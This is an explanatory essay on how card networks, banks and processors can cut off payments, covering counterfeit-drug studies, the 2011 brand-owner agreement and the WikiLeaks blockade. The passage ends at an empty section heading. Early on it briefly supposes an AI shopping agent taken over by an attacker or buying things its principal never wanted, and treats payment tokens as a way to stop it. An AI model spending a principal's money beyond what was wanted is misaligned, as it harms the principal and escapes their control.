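# Payment networks as chokepoints, from WikiLeaks to AI agents

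## How a card payment works and who can refuse it

Payment networks such as Visa and Mastercard link the banks on both sides of a card payment and set the rules those banks must follow. Few businesses can sell online without them, so a business refused by a network, or by a bank or processor working under its rules, may have no other practical way to take money from its customers. This makes the card system a chokepoint, a service that many depend on, few provide and nobody can quickly replace. Over the past two decades, companies in this system have cut off online casinos, sellers of counterfeit pills, the leak publisher WikiLeaks, payday lenders and the pornography site Pornhub. They acted sometimes on their own judgment, sometimes after informal pressure from officials, and sometimes because the law required it.

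AI agents have begun to spend money through the same system. An agent here is a program that uses an AI model to act for a person or organisation (its principal) and can pay for things with the principal's money. An agent may have to be stopped, for example because an attacker has taken it over or because it keeps buying things its principal never wanted. Whether the companies that move the money should be able to stop it, given how they have used that power on people and businesses, depends in large part on which company refuses the payment and under what rules.

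### One purchase, five parties

Take a customer who buys a $60 pair of headphones from a web shop. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, a study of how sellers of counterfeit drugs and software got paid, count at least five parties to such a sale. The cardholder has a card from an issuing bank. The shop, or merchant, has an account with an acquiring bank, which takes in card payments on its behalf. The network sits between the two banks. (Mastercard calls this a "four-party" system, because it leaves itself out of the count.)

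The customer types in her card number, whose leading digits identify the issuing bank. The shop sends the number and the $60 price to its acquiring bank, which sends a request across the network to the issuing bank. The issuing bank's computer checks her available funds, the size of the charge, the country, the acquiring bank and the seller's line of business. If the issuing bank approves, it puts a hold on the $60 and sends its answer back to the shop, often within seconds. This step is called authorisation, and no money has moved yet.

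Settlement comes later, typically in a daily batch. The issuing bank pays the acquiring bank the price less a fee, and the acquiring bank takes its own cut and pays the shop the rest. The acquiring bank can also refuse at this stage, by freezing the shop's account after settlement. It then holds the shop's money, whereas a bank that declines a charge at authorisation only prevents a sale. According to Mastercard's *2025 Form 10-K*, its annual filing with the US securities regulator, the company guarantees many of the payments that issuing banks owe acquiring banks, but not those that acquiring banks owe merchants.

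The acquiring side assigns each seller a merchant category code, a four-digit number that identifies the seller's line of business to the issuing bank. Pharmacies have 5912, and online betting falls under 7995. The code lets a bank refuse a whole trade without examining individual sellers. Networks also use the codes. Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025) requires acquiring banks to register online sellers of adult content, gambling, medicines, tobacco and cryptocurrency, among others, before taking payments for them. The bank must supply every web address and affirm that the seller operates only where the bank has confirmed the trade to be legal. A seller cannot safely avoid these requirements by taking a more innocuous code, because miscoding is itself a violation.

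Many small sellers never deal with an acquiring bank. They sign up with a payment processor such as Stripe or PayPal, which has its own contract with an acquiring bank and pools many sellers under it. The bank is still liable for every sale, so the processor can only accept the kinds of seller the bank will tolerate. Pooling also creates an opening for fraud. McCoy and colleagues describe criminal resellers who registered multiple shell companies and ran other merchants' sales through the shells' accounts, which is partly why networks police so closely who is behind each account.

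### Who can refuse, and how far a refusal reaches

| Who decides | What the decision can be | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing bank | Decline a charge, block a category code, cancel a card | One cardholder, or all of the bank's cardholders |
| Network | Write a rule, fine or exclude a bank, demand that a bank end a seller's violation | Up to every card and every seller on the network |
| Acquiring bank | Close a merchant account, hold its revenue | One seller and everyone who wants to pay it |
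| Payment processor | Drop a seller or a line of business | One seller, or all sellers of that kind on its books |
| Merchant | Decline the sale | One buyer |

The card networks have a much wider reach than the other parties in the table. Visa's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) says its networks processed 257.5 billion transactions in the year to September 2025, and counts 4.9 billion Visa cards and other payment credentials, more than 175 million merchant locations and nearly 14,500 financial institutions. Visa's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) reported quarterly payments volume above $4 trillion for the first time. Mastercard handled 175.5 billion transactions in 2025 and had about 3.4 billion cards in circulation. A customer dropped by one bank can, at least in principle, try thousands of others, but a rule from either network binds all the banks on it at once.

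A network seldom acts against a seller directly. It puts pressure on the acquiring bank, mainly by fining it. Mastercard runs a programme that investigates merchants for "illegal or brand-damaging" transactions. "Brand-damaging" covers conduct that, in Mastercard's own opinion, damages or may damage its goodwill or reputation, so a lawful sale can qualify. An investigation can begin with a referral from the police, a government agency, a copyright or trademark owner, or an industry group, or with a cardholder's complaint. The acquiring bank has two business days to report its findings if a government body initiated the case, and five in most other cases. The procedure does not require a government referral to be backed by a court order.

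Mastercard may charge the acquiring bank $200,000 for each offending seller, or $2,500 a day if the bank can prove that the violation began less than 80 days before the notice. Mastercard may reduce the sum only if the violation stops within two business days, by 75% for a bank that employs an approved monitoring firm and by 25% for a bank that doesn't. Visa also fines acquiring banks under its own programme, which McCoy and colleagues describe.

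Suppose a small shop takes $20,000 a month in card payments and pays its acquiring bank 2%. The bank collects $400 a month and may pass most of it on to the issuing bank and the network. One $200,000 fine would equal 500 months of that gross income. The bank therefore has little reason to spend a week checking whether a complaint is true, and the discount for speed gives it a reason not to. These numbers are invented except for the fine, but banks would probably drop small, doubtful sellers well before any rule requires it.

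MacDonald (2023) argues in *The Algorithmic Moderation of Sexual Expression* that the networks can deny service to a business while bearing little of the blame, because banks and processors must enforce the networks' standards or risk fines and the loss of valuable contracts. Her subject is pornography, where critics are most vocal, and she infers the networks' motive from this pattern. But the structure she describes matches Mastercard's rulebook. The bank signs the contract with the seller, closes the account and pays the penalty, so the seller has only the bank to argue with.

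### The list of terminated merchants

Before signing a new merchant, every acquiring bank on Mastercard's network must search a database called Mastercard Alert to Control High-risk Merchants, or MATCH (the current version is MATCH Pro). It lists merchants whose previous acquiring banks reported them when ending the relationship, so a seller that loses its account may be found there when it applies elsewhere.

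Acquiring banks add merchants to MATCH, Mastercard's database, as do some processors with Mastercard's approval. A bank must add a merchant within five calendar days once it has decided to end the relationship and has reason to believe that one of eleven grounds applies. The duty holds even if the merchant chose to leave. Some grounds are serious, such as illegal transactions or laundering other sellers' sales. Others are closer to bad luck or carelessness, such as insolvency, a data breach that led to fraud, failure to meet the card industry's security standard, or a breach of Mastercard's rules on how to accept cards. Another ground is identity theft, so the name in the database may be the victim's. Mastercard (2025), in its privacy notice for MATCH, describes the entries as merchants "terminated for fraud", but the grounds in its rulebook are much broader.

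Too many chargebacks, which are payments that the cardholder's bank reverses after a dispute, put a merchant on the list. Acquiring banks used to interpret even this numerical test inconsistently, according to The Green Sheet, a trade magazine for the payments industry. Mastercard's clarified standard requires a chargeback ratio above 1.5% and at least $5,000 in chargebacks.

The system deletes an entry after five years. An entry can identify people as well as companies, because a search can match on an owner's name, telephone number, home address or date of birth, and even on names that only sound alike. Closing the company and opening another therefore may not keep the owner from being found.

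Getting off the list early is hard. Mastercard will consider removing an entry only if the bank that made it reports that it did so in error, or if the merchant was listed for failing the security standard and has since met it. A merchant can't get removed because it has paid its debts, changed its management or reduced its chargebacks. A merchant that believes it was listed in error must persuade the bank that listed it. Mastercard stores the data but makes the banks responsible for its accuracy, and where appropriate it forwards requests from people on the list to the bank concerned.

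Ken Musante, a payments consultant, writes in The Green Sheet's *Mastercard Alert to Control High Risk Merchants (MATCH) Pro* that acquiring banks once had no obligation to answer a merchant that disputed its entry on the MATCH list, and that many processors routinely ignored such inquiries. Banks must now reply to a removal request within 30 days and disclose the reason code, a change he calls overdue. Listed merchants still have no equivalent of the appeal Mastercard offers banks, which can contest their bills after a data breach in writing for a $5,000 fee.

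Being listed on MATCH may affect a merchant almost as much as a ban would. Officially the list is a source of information, and Mastercard states that a bank may take on a merchant it finds there. Musante agrees that it is "a risk tool, not a blacklist", but adds that many acquiring banks will not approve a listed merchant whatever the reason code. Banks that do accept listed merchants charge them much more.

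Since 24 July 2026, Mastercard has given acquiring banks and processors 72 hours to investigate a suspected scam seller, according to *Mastercard's New Scam Merchant Rules in 2026*, a page from the merchant services vendor Corepay. The processor Checkout.com confirms in a help page, *What changes is Mastercard making to its scam monitoring program*, that it must report to MATCH any seller it terminates for scams. If it clears a seller, it must keep a written record of its reasons for Mastercard.

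### What a seller loses with its account

A seller cut off from card payments loses future sales and may also lose access to money it has already earned. Cardholders can dispute a charge many months after settlement, and if the seller has vanished by then, the acquiring bank pays. Banks protect themselves by keeping part of the seller's revenue for a while before releasing it, a practice called a holdback. McCoy and colleagues found that banks commonly keep 10% for 90 to 180 days in trades they consider high-risk.

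A hypothetical high-risk seller takes $500,000 a month, and its bank holds 10% of that for 180 days. The bank retains $50,000 each month and releases it six months later, so after the first six months it holds about $300,000 at any time. With a 90-day holdback, it would hold about $150,000. If the bank closes the account, it can use this money to cover chargebacks and network fines, and if there is a complaint of criminality, the seller can lose all of it. These proportions are ordinary for such trades, according to McCoy and colleagues.

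A seller of fake pills that loses its web address can buy another within minutes for a few dollars, but a new banking relationship takes weeks to set up. This delay made payments an attractive target for people who wanted to shut such sellers down. A seller who has done nothing wrong faces the same delay if its bank drops it.

### Three questions, and two sides of a payment

Three questions help people judge a cutoff on more than whether they like its target. The first is legitimacy, or whether the company had the right to stop the payment. A law or court order may have required it, a contract may have allowed it, or the company may simply have had the ability. The second is accountability, or whether the company must give reasons and whether anyone can correct a mistake. The third is abuse risk, or how easily the same power could serve another end, such as silencing a critic, pleasing an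 official or hurting a competitor. A cutoff can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a bank that closes a proven fraudster's account has a strong claim to legitimacy, but it is still unaccountable if it gives no reasons.

Mastercard's rules for merchants are contractual and, as written, give it wide discretion to decide what damages its brand. They give sellers little means of getting a decision corrected. A great many outsiders can trigger an investigation, but only the actual episodes can show how often they do so in bad faith.

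Nearly all the well-known cutoffs stopped a payee, someone trying to receive money. Fines on acquiring banks, holdbacks and MATCH all exist to control payees. An AI agent that shops for its principal is a payer, and the controls on payers start with the issuing bank, which can decline the charge or cancel the card. Under its general rulebook, Mastercard (2026) also controls tokens, the numbers that stand in for a card on a phone or other device. It allocates each token itself unless it has approved another arrangement. For mobile devices, it requires issuing banks to refuse a token if they don't know the cardholder, if the firm requesting the token lacks approval, or if the cardholder appears to be in a place under US sanctions. Agent tokens extend this method by giving an AI agent its own substitute number, which the bank or network can cancel without cancelling the card.

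Blocking a payer usually does less harm than blocking a payee. The payer keeps her money, can often use another bank's card, and has no funds held back. A blocked payee loses all its card customers at once, and perhaps several months of reserves. But blocking a payer can be harder to notice, because a declined charge doesn't close a shop and the cardholder may never learn which company refused it. AI agents can also receive payments if they sell services for their principals, and the existing controls on merchants would then apply to whoever holds the account.

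## The first payment cutoffs and their measured effect, 2004–2012

A seller depends so heavily on its merchant account that anyone who can get a bank to close the account can seriously damage the seller. Between 2004 and 2012, Congress ordered US financial firms to block payments for illegal gambling, a publisher of photographs sued the card networks for refusing to cut off pirates, and makers of branded goods obtained cutoffs through an agreement that the White House had encouraged. The last campaign hit sellers of fake pills and software. Computer scientists were already making test purchases from those sellers, so they could observe what happened when the accounts closed.

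### A law for gambling and a lawsuit over photographs

Regulations under the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006 require financial firms to identify and block payments for illegal online gambling, which the category code for betting helps them do. *Internet Payment Blockades* (Bridy, 2015), a law review article on cutting off accused pirates and counterfeiters, contrasts this direct command with the behind-the-scenes pressure that officials used elsewhere. The gambling cutoff has the best claim to legitimacy of any in this period, because elected legislators ordered it in public. It is less clear whether it stopped much gambling. Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, wrote in a comment under an article by the security news site Krebs on Security (2012) that people could still fund online gambling without Visa or Mastercard if they cared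 enough to find out how.

No statute specified what the networks had to do about stolen photographs. In 2004, Perfect 10, a publisher that sold subscriptions to pictures of models, sued Visa, Mastercard and several firms that handled card payments. It said that certain websites were selling stolen copies of its pictures and that it had sent Visa notices naming the sites. Visa admitted receiving the notices but had not acted on them. A district court dismissed the case, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal by two votes to one in *Perfect 10, Inc. v. Visa International Service Association* (2007).

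US courts can hold one company liable for another's copyright infringement on two main grounds. A contributory infringer knows about specific infringements and either encourages or materially contributes to them. A vicarious infringer profits directly from an infringement that it has the right and practical ability to stop. Both claims against Visa depended on whether the power to stop a payment makes a company a participant in whatever the payment is for.

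Judge Milan Smith, writing for the majority, said that processing payments for the sites did not make Visa liable for their infringement. Infringement consists of copying, distributing and displaying the pictures, and none of that happens on a card network. Payment makes infringement more profitable, but the sites could still copy pictures without it. Visa's contracts allowed it to put financial pressure on a site, but Visa could not delete the pictures or take the site offline, so it did not control the infringement. Smith also worried that if a card network provided the "site and facilities" for infringement, the makers of computer displays and storage devices might too.

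Judge Alex Kozinski dissented, arguing that payment is part of the infringement because a pirate who sells pictures has to get paid. The same court had already held that a search engine could be liable for helping people find infringing images, and he saw no reason to treat the company that moved the money more leniently. He also argued that the networks' contracts let them demand that a seller stop illegal activity, and that the legal test required only that they be able to stop *or limit* it. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, quoted his comparison with a drug deal, in which nobody would consider the person carrying the money less involved than the person who finds the seller, and found his opinion more persuasive as a reading of current law, at least on contributory liability. Goldman (2007), in *Credit Card Providers Aren’t Liable for Third Party Infringement*, thought the majority had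 generally reached the right result, despite problems with the details.

Bridy considers the majority's distinction between payment companies and search engines strained, but still defends the outcome. Congress had given search engines a legal safe harbour if they met certain conditions, but had given payment companies nothing similar, so a loss would have exposed Visa to crippling damages. This seems a better argument for the decision than the claim that Visa lacked control. Withdrawing card payments could limit illegal sales a great deal, as events in 2011 and 2012 would show, but it doesn't follow that a company should pay damages whenever it fails to withdraw them.

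The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2008, leaving the networks free to ignore or act on notices like Perfect 10's.

### The agreement of 2011

In 2010 and 2011, members of Congress introduced three bills that would have required payment companies to cut off foreign websites accused of piracy or counterfeiting. The best known, the Stop Online Piracy Act, failed after huge public protests, mainly over its plan to block web addresses. By then, the payment companies had agreed to similar measures, after the White House's Intellectual Property Enforcement Coordinator encouraged talks between them and the owners of trademarks and copyrights. American Express, Discover, Mastercard, PayPal and Visa adopted "best practices" on 16 May 2011, and the rights owners adopted a matching set in July.

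The agreement is formally voluntary and not legally binding, but Bridy calls it coerced self-regulation, in which an industry writes its own rules because it expects the government to impose some otherwise. The first of the three bills was already before Congress when the companies were negotiating, and the coordinator publicly claimed credit for the result. When Bridy's side asked for the records, the office found more than 60 relevant documents and at first withheld them all, partly under an exemption for government policymaking, even though it called its approach "non-regulatory". It released them after repeated requests. Officials were promoting a general procedure here, rather than the cutoff of one named organisation as with WikiLeaks, but the companies still had reason to think that refusing would lead to a law.

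Suppose a handbag maker finds a website selling copies of its bags. It files a complaint through a web portal that the International AntiCounterfeiting Coalition, a trade group, launched in January 2012 under the name RogueBlock. Access cost $6,000 a year plus $3,900 for setup and maintenance, and each rights owner could file up to 25 complaints a month. The complaint must:

- describe the infringement and identify the website;
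- show that the site accepts the payment company's cards, for which a screenshot of the logo is enough;
- include a copy of a warning letter to the site, or a statement that the site has no licence to sell the goods;
- prove that the complainant owns the trademark or copyright.

The handbag maker doesn't have to buy a bag or speak to the seller.

The coalition's staff check that the complaint is complete and then send a "trace message", an attempt to buy from the site with a valid card that the issuer has set to decline. No goods ship, but the attempt shows which merchant account the site uses. Visa and Mastercard pass the complaint to the acquiring bank behind that account, which investigates. PayPal and American Express deal with sellers directly, so they investigate complaints themselves.

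The seller must then produce "credible evidence" that its sales are legitimate. If it doesn't, or if the investigator reasonably concludes that it is selling counterfeits, it must stop the sales. If it continues, the bank or payment company must suspend or end its service for payments from US account holders. The text gives the seller a chance to stop first, but the coalition told its members that termination was the typical result. Complainants can follow the case and see the outcome on the portal.

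A seller that believes it has been wronged can ask the company that cut it off for a "prompt review". The agreement doesn't define "prompt", suspend the termination during the review, or provide an outside arbiter. If the seller offers good evidence, the payment company may ask the rights owner to cover any legal costs from the dispute. Bridy reads this clause as letting the payment company keep a probably innocent seller cut off as long as the rights owner accepts the risk.

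Her main objection is that the process is unfair. In a lawsuit, the trademark owner would have to prove infringement, but here the seller has to prove its innocence to a bank with no particular expertise in trademark law. Large rights owners are also valuable customers of the payment companies, which gives those companies another reason to side with them. Bridy proposes review by a neutral party with legal expertise. This was a realistic proposal, because an agreement between copyright owners and US broadband providers that same year let customers appeal to an independent arbitrator and suspended penalties during the appeal.

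By 2013, the coalition was reporting more than 2,100 terminated merchant accounts and complaints covering 7,500 websites. As of October 2012, no seller had disputed a complaint made through the portal, but this is weak evidence that the complaints were accurate. Most of these sellers probably were counterfeiters with no defence, but an innocent seller would also have had little reason to expect much from an appeal to the company that had just cut it off.

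Bridy worries less about the agreement's reach abroad, because it blocks only payments from US account holders. The earlier case of AllofMP3, a Russian music site, shows why that limit is important. The site sold songs for 10 to 20 cents each when iTunes charged 99. A Russian court found that its operator had not infringed copyright, because he paid part of the revenue to a Russian royalty society. In September 2006 an international record industry federation persuaded Visa and Mastercard to stop processing payments for the site, including payments that were legal in Russia. A Russian court later ruled that the site's acquiring bank had to process its Visa payments, but by then the site had shut down and Russia had changed its law.

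Under the 2011 rules, AllofMP3 could have kept its Russian customers but would still have lost its American ones. Bridy points out, though, that a foreign shop that ships goods to the US has to obey US law as well.

Visa gave its banks a stronger reason to cooperate. From June 2011, according to McCoy and colleagues, Visa classified online pharmacies as high-risk, alongside gambling, under its Global Brand Protection Program. To sign new high-risk online sellers, an acquiring bank needed $100 million in equity capital and a good record in Visa's risk programmes. From December, payment processors that dealt with such sellers also had to register. Visa listed unlawful prescription drug sales and counterfeit sales as examples of illegal transactions and raised the fines for banks that handled them.

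### Which banks took the spammers' money

Spammers usually advertise for an affiliate programme, a business that supplies the online shop, takes the payments and arranges delivery. The programme pays the spammer a commission, typically 30–50% of each sale. Anyone hoping to disrupt this trade could target the emails, the web addresses, the servers, the suppliers or the payments.

*Click Trajectories* (2011), by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, set out to find the weakest of these. The team collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam between August and October 2010 and used automated browsers to visit the sites. It sorted those selling drugs, replica luxury goods or software into 45 affiliate programmes and shop brands. It then attempted 120 purchases with prepaid Visa cards, and 76 were authorised. The card issuer shared transaction records identifying the acquiring bank behind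 each sale.

This study counts 13 acquiring banks behind the 76 authorised purchases, although its list has 14 names. Three banks served the sites advertised in over 95% of the spam for these goods. That percentage weights each site by how heavily spammers advertised it, so it is not a share of sales. The researchers couldn't buy from every site, so they assumed that all sites in a programme used the same bank. Their repeat purchases supported this assumption with only two exceptions.

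Payments were the weakest point because they were both concentrated and hard to replace. Domain registration was concentrated too, with a single Russian registrar, NauNet, handling almost 40% of the spam-advertised domains, but domains were easy to replace. So were servers, since hijacked computers in Asia cost $5 to $10 per thousand. Levchenko and colleagues could not find anyone willing to open a merchant account in under five days, even among the middlemen who specialised in such accounts. The team kept buying for another four months, during which many programmes changed banks, but only one bank appeared that the team had not already seen.

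They suggested that US issuing banks refuse charges with certain category codes when they came from acquiring banks that served spammers, much as US banks already did with some gambling payments. This would have blocked payments without cooperation from a bank in Azerbaijan or Latvia. But it depended on sellers using the right codes. In 2010, 85% of the pharmacy purchases carried the correct code for drug stores. After Visa singled out the pharmacy codes in 2011, sellers began passing themselves off as grocers or cosmetics shops. McCoy and colleagues found false codes on almost half of pharmacy transactions over eight months, and on closer to 70% in the final two months. A blacklist by category code would probably have missed most of them.

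### What happened after a complaint

Brand owners instead targeted the merchant accounts. For *Priceless*, McCoy and colleagues followed 40 affiliate programmes for over two years, 25 selling drugs and 15 selling counterfeit software. They tried to place 676 orders and succeeded with 429, which went through 30 acquiring banks. Krebs on Security counts 25 banks because it leaves out five that handled only one or two purchases in less than a month, apparently as a trial.

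Targeted complaints to the card networks began in November 2011. The researchers obtained details of about 170 complaints against accounts used by more than 25 programmes. According to Krebs on Security, they had also submitted records of their own test purchases to the anti-counterfeiting coalition's database, and brand owners used those records in complaints. The researchers were therefore supplying evidence to the campaign they were measuring, and a brand owner without such help might have had less success.

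In all but a few cases, the account disappeared from the team's data within 30 days of the complaint. One pharmacy programme, PharmCash, had accounts at banks in Mauritius and Georgia. Complaints in mid-November 2011 identified both accounts, which took unusually long to disappear but were gone within two months. PharmCash opened another account at each bank. A second round of complaints apparently closed those, and PharmCash moved to two banks in China.

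McCoy and colleagues also compared what happened after accounts with and without a complaint went out of use. The table shows the outcome of the next purchase from the same programme.

| Next purchase | Pharmacy, no complaint | Pharmacy, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 49 (35%) | 3 (9%) | 18 (41%) | 2 (13%) |
| Went through a different bank | 66 (47%) | 25 (78%) | 18 (41%) | 8 (50%) |
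| No further successful purchase | 26 (18%) | 4 (13%) | 8 (18%) | 6 (38%) |

Complaints drove both pharmacies and software sellers away from their banks. But the pharmacies usually found another bank, and they were no more likely to stop taking payments than pharmacies whose accounts had closed for other reasons. The share of software sellers with no further successful purchase doubled. That difference rests on only six software accounts, so it would be weak evidence by itself.

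The rest of the evidence on software also suggests that payment cutoffs disrupted sales. A single large software company drove the campaign, complaining about every programme and pursuing each new account almost as soon as it opened. In late November 2011 the programme OEMPay told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A participant on a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era" ("OEM" being the trade's name for pirated software), and a week later reported that all the programmes had closed. Savage told Krebs on Security that the company had all but shut down the business, including sales of other companies' software. A banking crisis involving one of the sellers' Latvian banks caused some of the disruption at about the same time, but it doesn't explain why the sellers had such trouble finding replacements.

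The pharmacy trade was larger and more profitable, and the complaints against it were less comprehensive, but it still suffered. The manager of one pharmacy programme claimed on a forum that Visa had begun fining sellers $25,000 for every domain that offered Viagra, Cialis or other branded drugs, and that some banks had stopped taking pharmacies altogether. Switching banks could also cost a programme the holdback at its old bank, which was often more than $1 million.

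Savage put the net revenue of pharmacy programmes at only 10–20% of gross sales. At that rate, a programme that sold $1 million of pills a month and lost a holdback of $600,000 when its account closed would need three to six months of net revenue to make up the loss, even if its spammers stayed. Spammers often left, because they worked on commission and had little reason to advertise for a shop that couldn't take payments.

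### How the sellers responded

A trademark complaint had to connect a website to a merchant account, so many sellers tried to keep investigators from completing a purchase. Over two years, 14 pharmacy programmes phoned the researchers to confirm their orders. Others blocked cards from particular issuing banks, so the team had to get cards from several banks. Two programmes demanded scans of driving licences and of bank cards or statements, and a third, Club-first, began asking new customers for a prescription, which a lawful pharmacy would require.

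These checks also kept out real customers. After the programme RxPayouts demanded photo identification in January 2012, one affiliate complained that his new customers were all cancelling, and another said that only about 10% of his orders were going through. Both accounts are anecdotes from people with a grievance. Some programmes instead stopped accepting new customers. Earlier research by some of the same team had found that repeat orders could make up 30% of sales, so these programmes might have been giving up the other 70%.

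A cheaper tactic was to stop selling the complainant's brand. Only a brand's owner could complain that a site was selling it without permission, so two software programmes dropped the products of the company behind the campaign and went on selling counterfeits of other brands. Their banks kept serving them despite several complaints. Pharmacies began selling sildenafil instead of Viagra, although McCoy and colleagues thought that customers might not recognise the generic name and that the networks could still act over patents. Relying on brand owners to complain is a weakness in the procedure as a way of protecting the public, because a dangerous pill with no brand name may have nobody to complain about it.

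Other sellers hid their sales by using someone else's merchant account. One software programme took payments through a car rental agency in Spain, and two drug sellers used an online wallet provider's account. These arrangements broke the networks' rules, so many banks closed the accounts as soon as they found out, even if no brand owner had complained.

Sellers that lost card payments altogether tried Western Union, electronic cheques, cash on delivery, PayPal and Bitcoin, but none was a good substitute. Cards had brought in over 95% of the revenue at one large online pharmacy, and Savage said sales fell by an order of magnitude without them because American customers wouldn't use unfamiliar ways to pay. The exceptions, he said, were buyers with a strong motive, such as people looking for oxycodone or victims of ransomware.

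### Why the cutoffs worked, and what went unmeasured

The software campaign succeeded because few banks would take these sellers, purchases were traceable, and the software company kept complaining. (Means of payment may or may not be as scarce for AI agents.) Anyone who could complete a small purchase could identify the bank handling a site's payments, at a cost of a few tens of dollars. Closing an occasional account mostly sent sellers to another bank, as happened with the pharmacies. But the software company made banks expect that any new account would bring more complaints, which deterred even those that specialised in risky clients.

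The size of the effect is harder to measure. All the test purchases used Visa cards, so the two studies provide little evidence about Mastercard, although few of the pharmacy programmes could get Mastercard accounts. The second study included few purchases between April and August 2011, and some sellers may have refused orders because they had spotted the researchers. It also had no systematic data on sales before and after the complaints. The claim that counterfeit software sales collapsed therefore relies on refused orders, closures and what sellers told each other.

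Neither study was designed to measure how often lawful sellers lost their accounts by mistake. McCoy and colleagues chose programmes that they already knew to be selling counterfeits or unlicensed drugs, so their results can't show how often a complaint would have closed an honest seller's account. Such a seller might have fared worse than the counterfeiters did. 33Drugs, one of the pharmacy programmes, had accounts at four banks at once and could switch to another when one closed. A small lawful shop is more likely to have a single account and no plan for losing it.

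## WikiLeaks, 2010–2019

WikiLeaks, Julian Assange's website for publishing secret documents from anonymous sources, relied mainly on donations. In the second half of 2010 it lost most of the usual ways to collect them. The pill sellers had lost their accounts over counterfeit goods, but no British or American court had found WikiLeaks guilty of a crime or ordered anyone to stop payments to it. The company that collected its donations spent years fighting one of the cutoffs in the Icelandic courts, so the case gives some idea of what a refused customer can recover.

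### From Moneybookers to Mastercard

In August 2010, Pentagon officials publicly threatened reprisals against Assange and WikiLeaks over leaked documents. Less than a week later, as Bridy recounts, the British payment processor Moneybookers (now Skrill) stopped accepting donations for WikiLeaks and closed its account. Its stated reason was that the US government had put WikiLeaks on a "terrorism watchlist".

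Another route for donations opened on 18 October, when DataCell, an Icelandic web-hosting company, signed contracts with two payment companies, Teller and Korta, explicitly to take donations for WikiLeaks, according to *The WikiLeaks Suit Against Visa and MasterCard* (2011), a post on the US blog Emptywheel. If a supporter gave €20 with a Visa card, the bank that issued the card sent the money through Visa to one of the two payment companies. That company paid DataCell, which passed the money to Sunshine Press Productions, the operator of WikiLeaks. Any company in this chain could block the donation by refusing to handle it.

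In late November WikiLeaks began publishing about 250,000 US State Department cables. PayPal cut it off in December, and Visa and Mastercard followed soon after. On 7 December Teller and Korta ended their service to DataCell. Western Union and Bank of America also cut off WikiLeaks, the digital rights network EDRi reported in *Banking blockade on Wikileaks broken by the Icelandic court* (2012). When a Forbes journalist asked Visa and Mastercard for their reasons, both declined to comment.

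DataCell said it served businesses, charities and humanitarian organisations as well as WikiLeaks. Because Teller and Korta had ended its service entirely, any other client that took card payments through DataCell would have lost those payments too, though nobody had accused those clients of anything.

### What officials did, and what people infer

The best evidence of informal pressure concerns Visa and Mastercard. WikiLeaks obtained and published documents connected with a European Commission investigation of the cutoff. Bridy, citing press reports about the documents, writes that they establish direct pressure on both companies from the staff of US lawmakers. She names Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, as one source of the pressure. *WikiLeaks and DataCell sue Visa/Valitor for 9 billion ISK* (2013), published on the pro-WikiLeaks site WL Central, also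 names the congressman Peter King. WikiLeaks was a party to the dispute and chose what to publish, so the documents may give an incomplete picture, but they are much better evidence of pressure than the order of events.

The evidence about the other companies is weaker. Moneybookers acted within days of the Pentagon's threats and mentioned a government list, which suggests that the threats influenced it but doesn't show that any official contacted it. PayPal made its decision soon after the cables were published, which could reflect a private call from an official or just a manager made nervous by the news. Companies might also have copied one another, since the last processor to serve an unpopular customer attracts all the criticism.

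Lieberman's public statements are easier to establish. When Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks documents in early December, without a court order, he called this the "right decision". A senator's approval has no legal force, but a committee chairman can hold hearings and promote legislation, which gives a payment company good reason to keep him happy.

The US government could also have stopped the payments formally through a Treasury sanctions listing, which would have made it illegal for American companies to send money to WikiLeaks. In *European Commission says WikiLeaks blockade does not break anti-trust rules*, a report by the financial technology news site Finextra, Assange says that American politicians pressured Visa and Mastercard into a cutoff that the Treasury had rejected.

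Bridy describes the cutoff as a series of business decisions by executives and their risk managers, but also as an expression of the government's wish to control information. Both can be true, because an official can make a customer look risky and leave the decision to the company's ordinary procedures, without explicitly threatening anyone. US courts have since had to decide when such persuasion becomes unconstitutional coercion, but the Icelandic courts gave WikiLeaks no ruling on that question.

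The risk of abuse was therefore high. The power that brand owners used against counterfeiters worked equally well against a publisher that had embarrassed the government. The politicians only had to influence a few companies and didn't have to prove in public that WikiLeaks had broken the law.

### The companies' case and the critics' case

Tim Buckingham, a partner at the law firm DLA Piper who specialises in card acquiring, argued in Electronic Payments International's *Valitor victory “only the first step” in battle with payments industry* that banks must be able to decide whom they do business with, and that sympathy for a particular customer shouldn't obscure this. He also denied that the cutoff prevented donations, arguing that charities had long raised money without merchant accounts and that supporters could write a cheque or send cash.

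The companies could also argue that network rules can allow action against a lawful business that damages the brand, as Mastercard's current rules do. They could add that WikiLeaks was publishing secret government documents, so a processor with business in the US could worry about prosecution or sanctions long before any court had ruled, and if it waited for a conviction, it might find that it had been helping a criminal for years.

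Kristinn Hrafnsson, the spokesman for WikiLeaks, thought the cutoff violated people's rights, because card companies were deciding how individuals could spend their own money. He said that companies trying to get rid of paper money had to behave responsibly. Dave Birch, chief executive of the payments consultancy Consult Hyperion, was less sure that electronic payment is a human right, but considered it "probably wrong to use the payments system as a policeman". What is allowed varies between countries, and even between groups within a country. Birch also objected to the cost. Even when the aim is good, such as stopping children from buying cigarettes, the payment system has to detect and filter the purchases, and law-abiding customers pay for this.

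Buckingham's argument is weaker for Visa and Mastercard than for a single bank, because a customer refused by one bank can try others. DataCell said it had looked for other companies to process its Visa and Mastercard payments and found none.

Legal exposure is a more serious defence, but the known facts support it only in part. A watchlist does not ban payments, and in 2007 Visa had persuaded the Ninth Circuit that processing a website's payments did not make it responsible for the site's copyright infringement. That decision did not protect Visa from criminal or sanctions law, so some caution was reasonable. That risk might have justified suspending payments while lawyers investigated, but it less clearly justified a cutoff that lasted more than two years without charges against WikiLeaks. The companies' claim to legitimacy therefore depends mostly on their contracts, and Iceland's highest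 court found no basis for the refusal in the one contract it examined.

### DataCell v. Valitor

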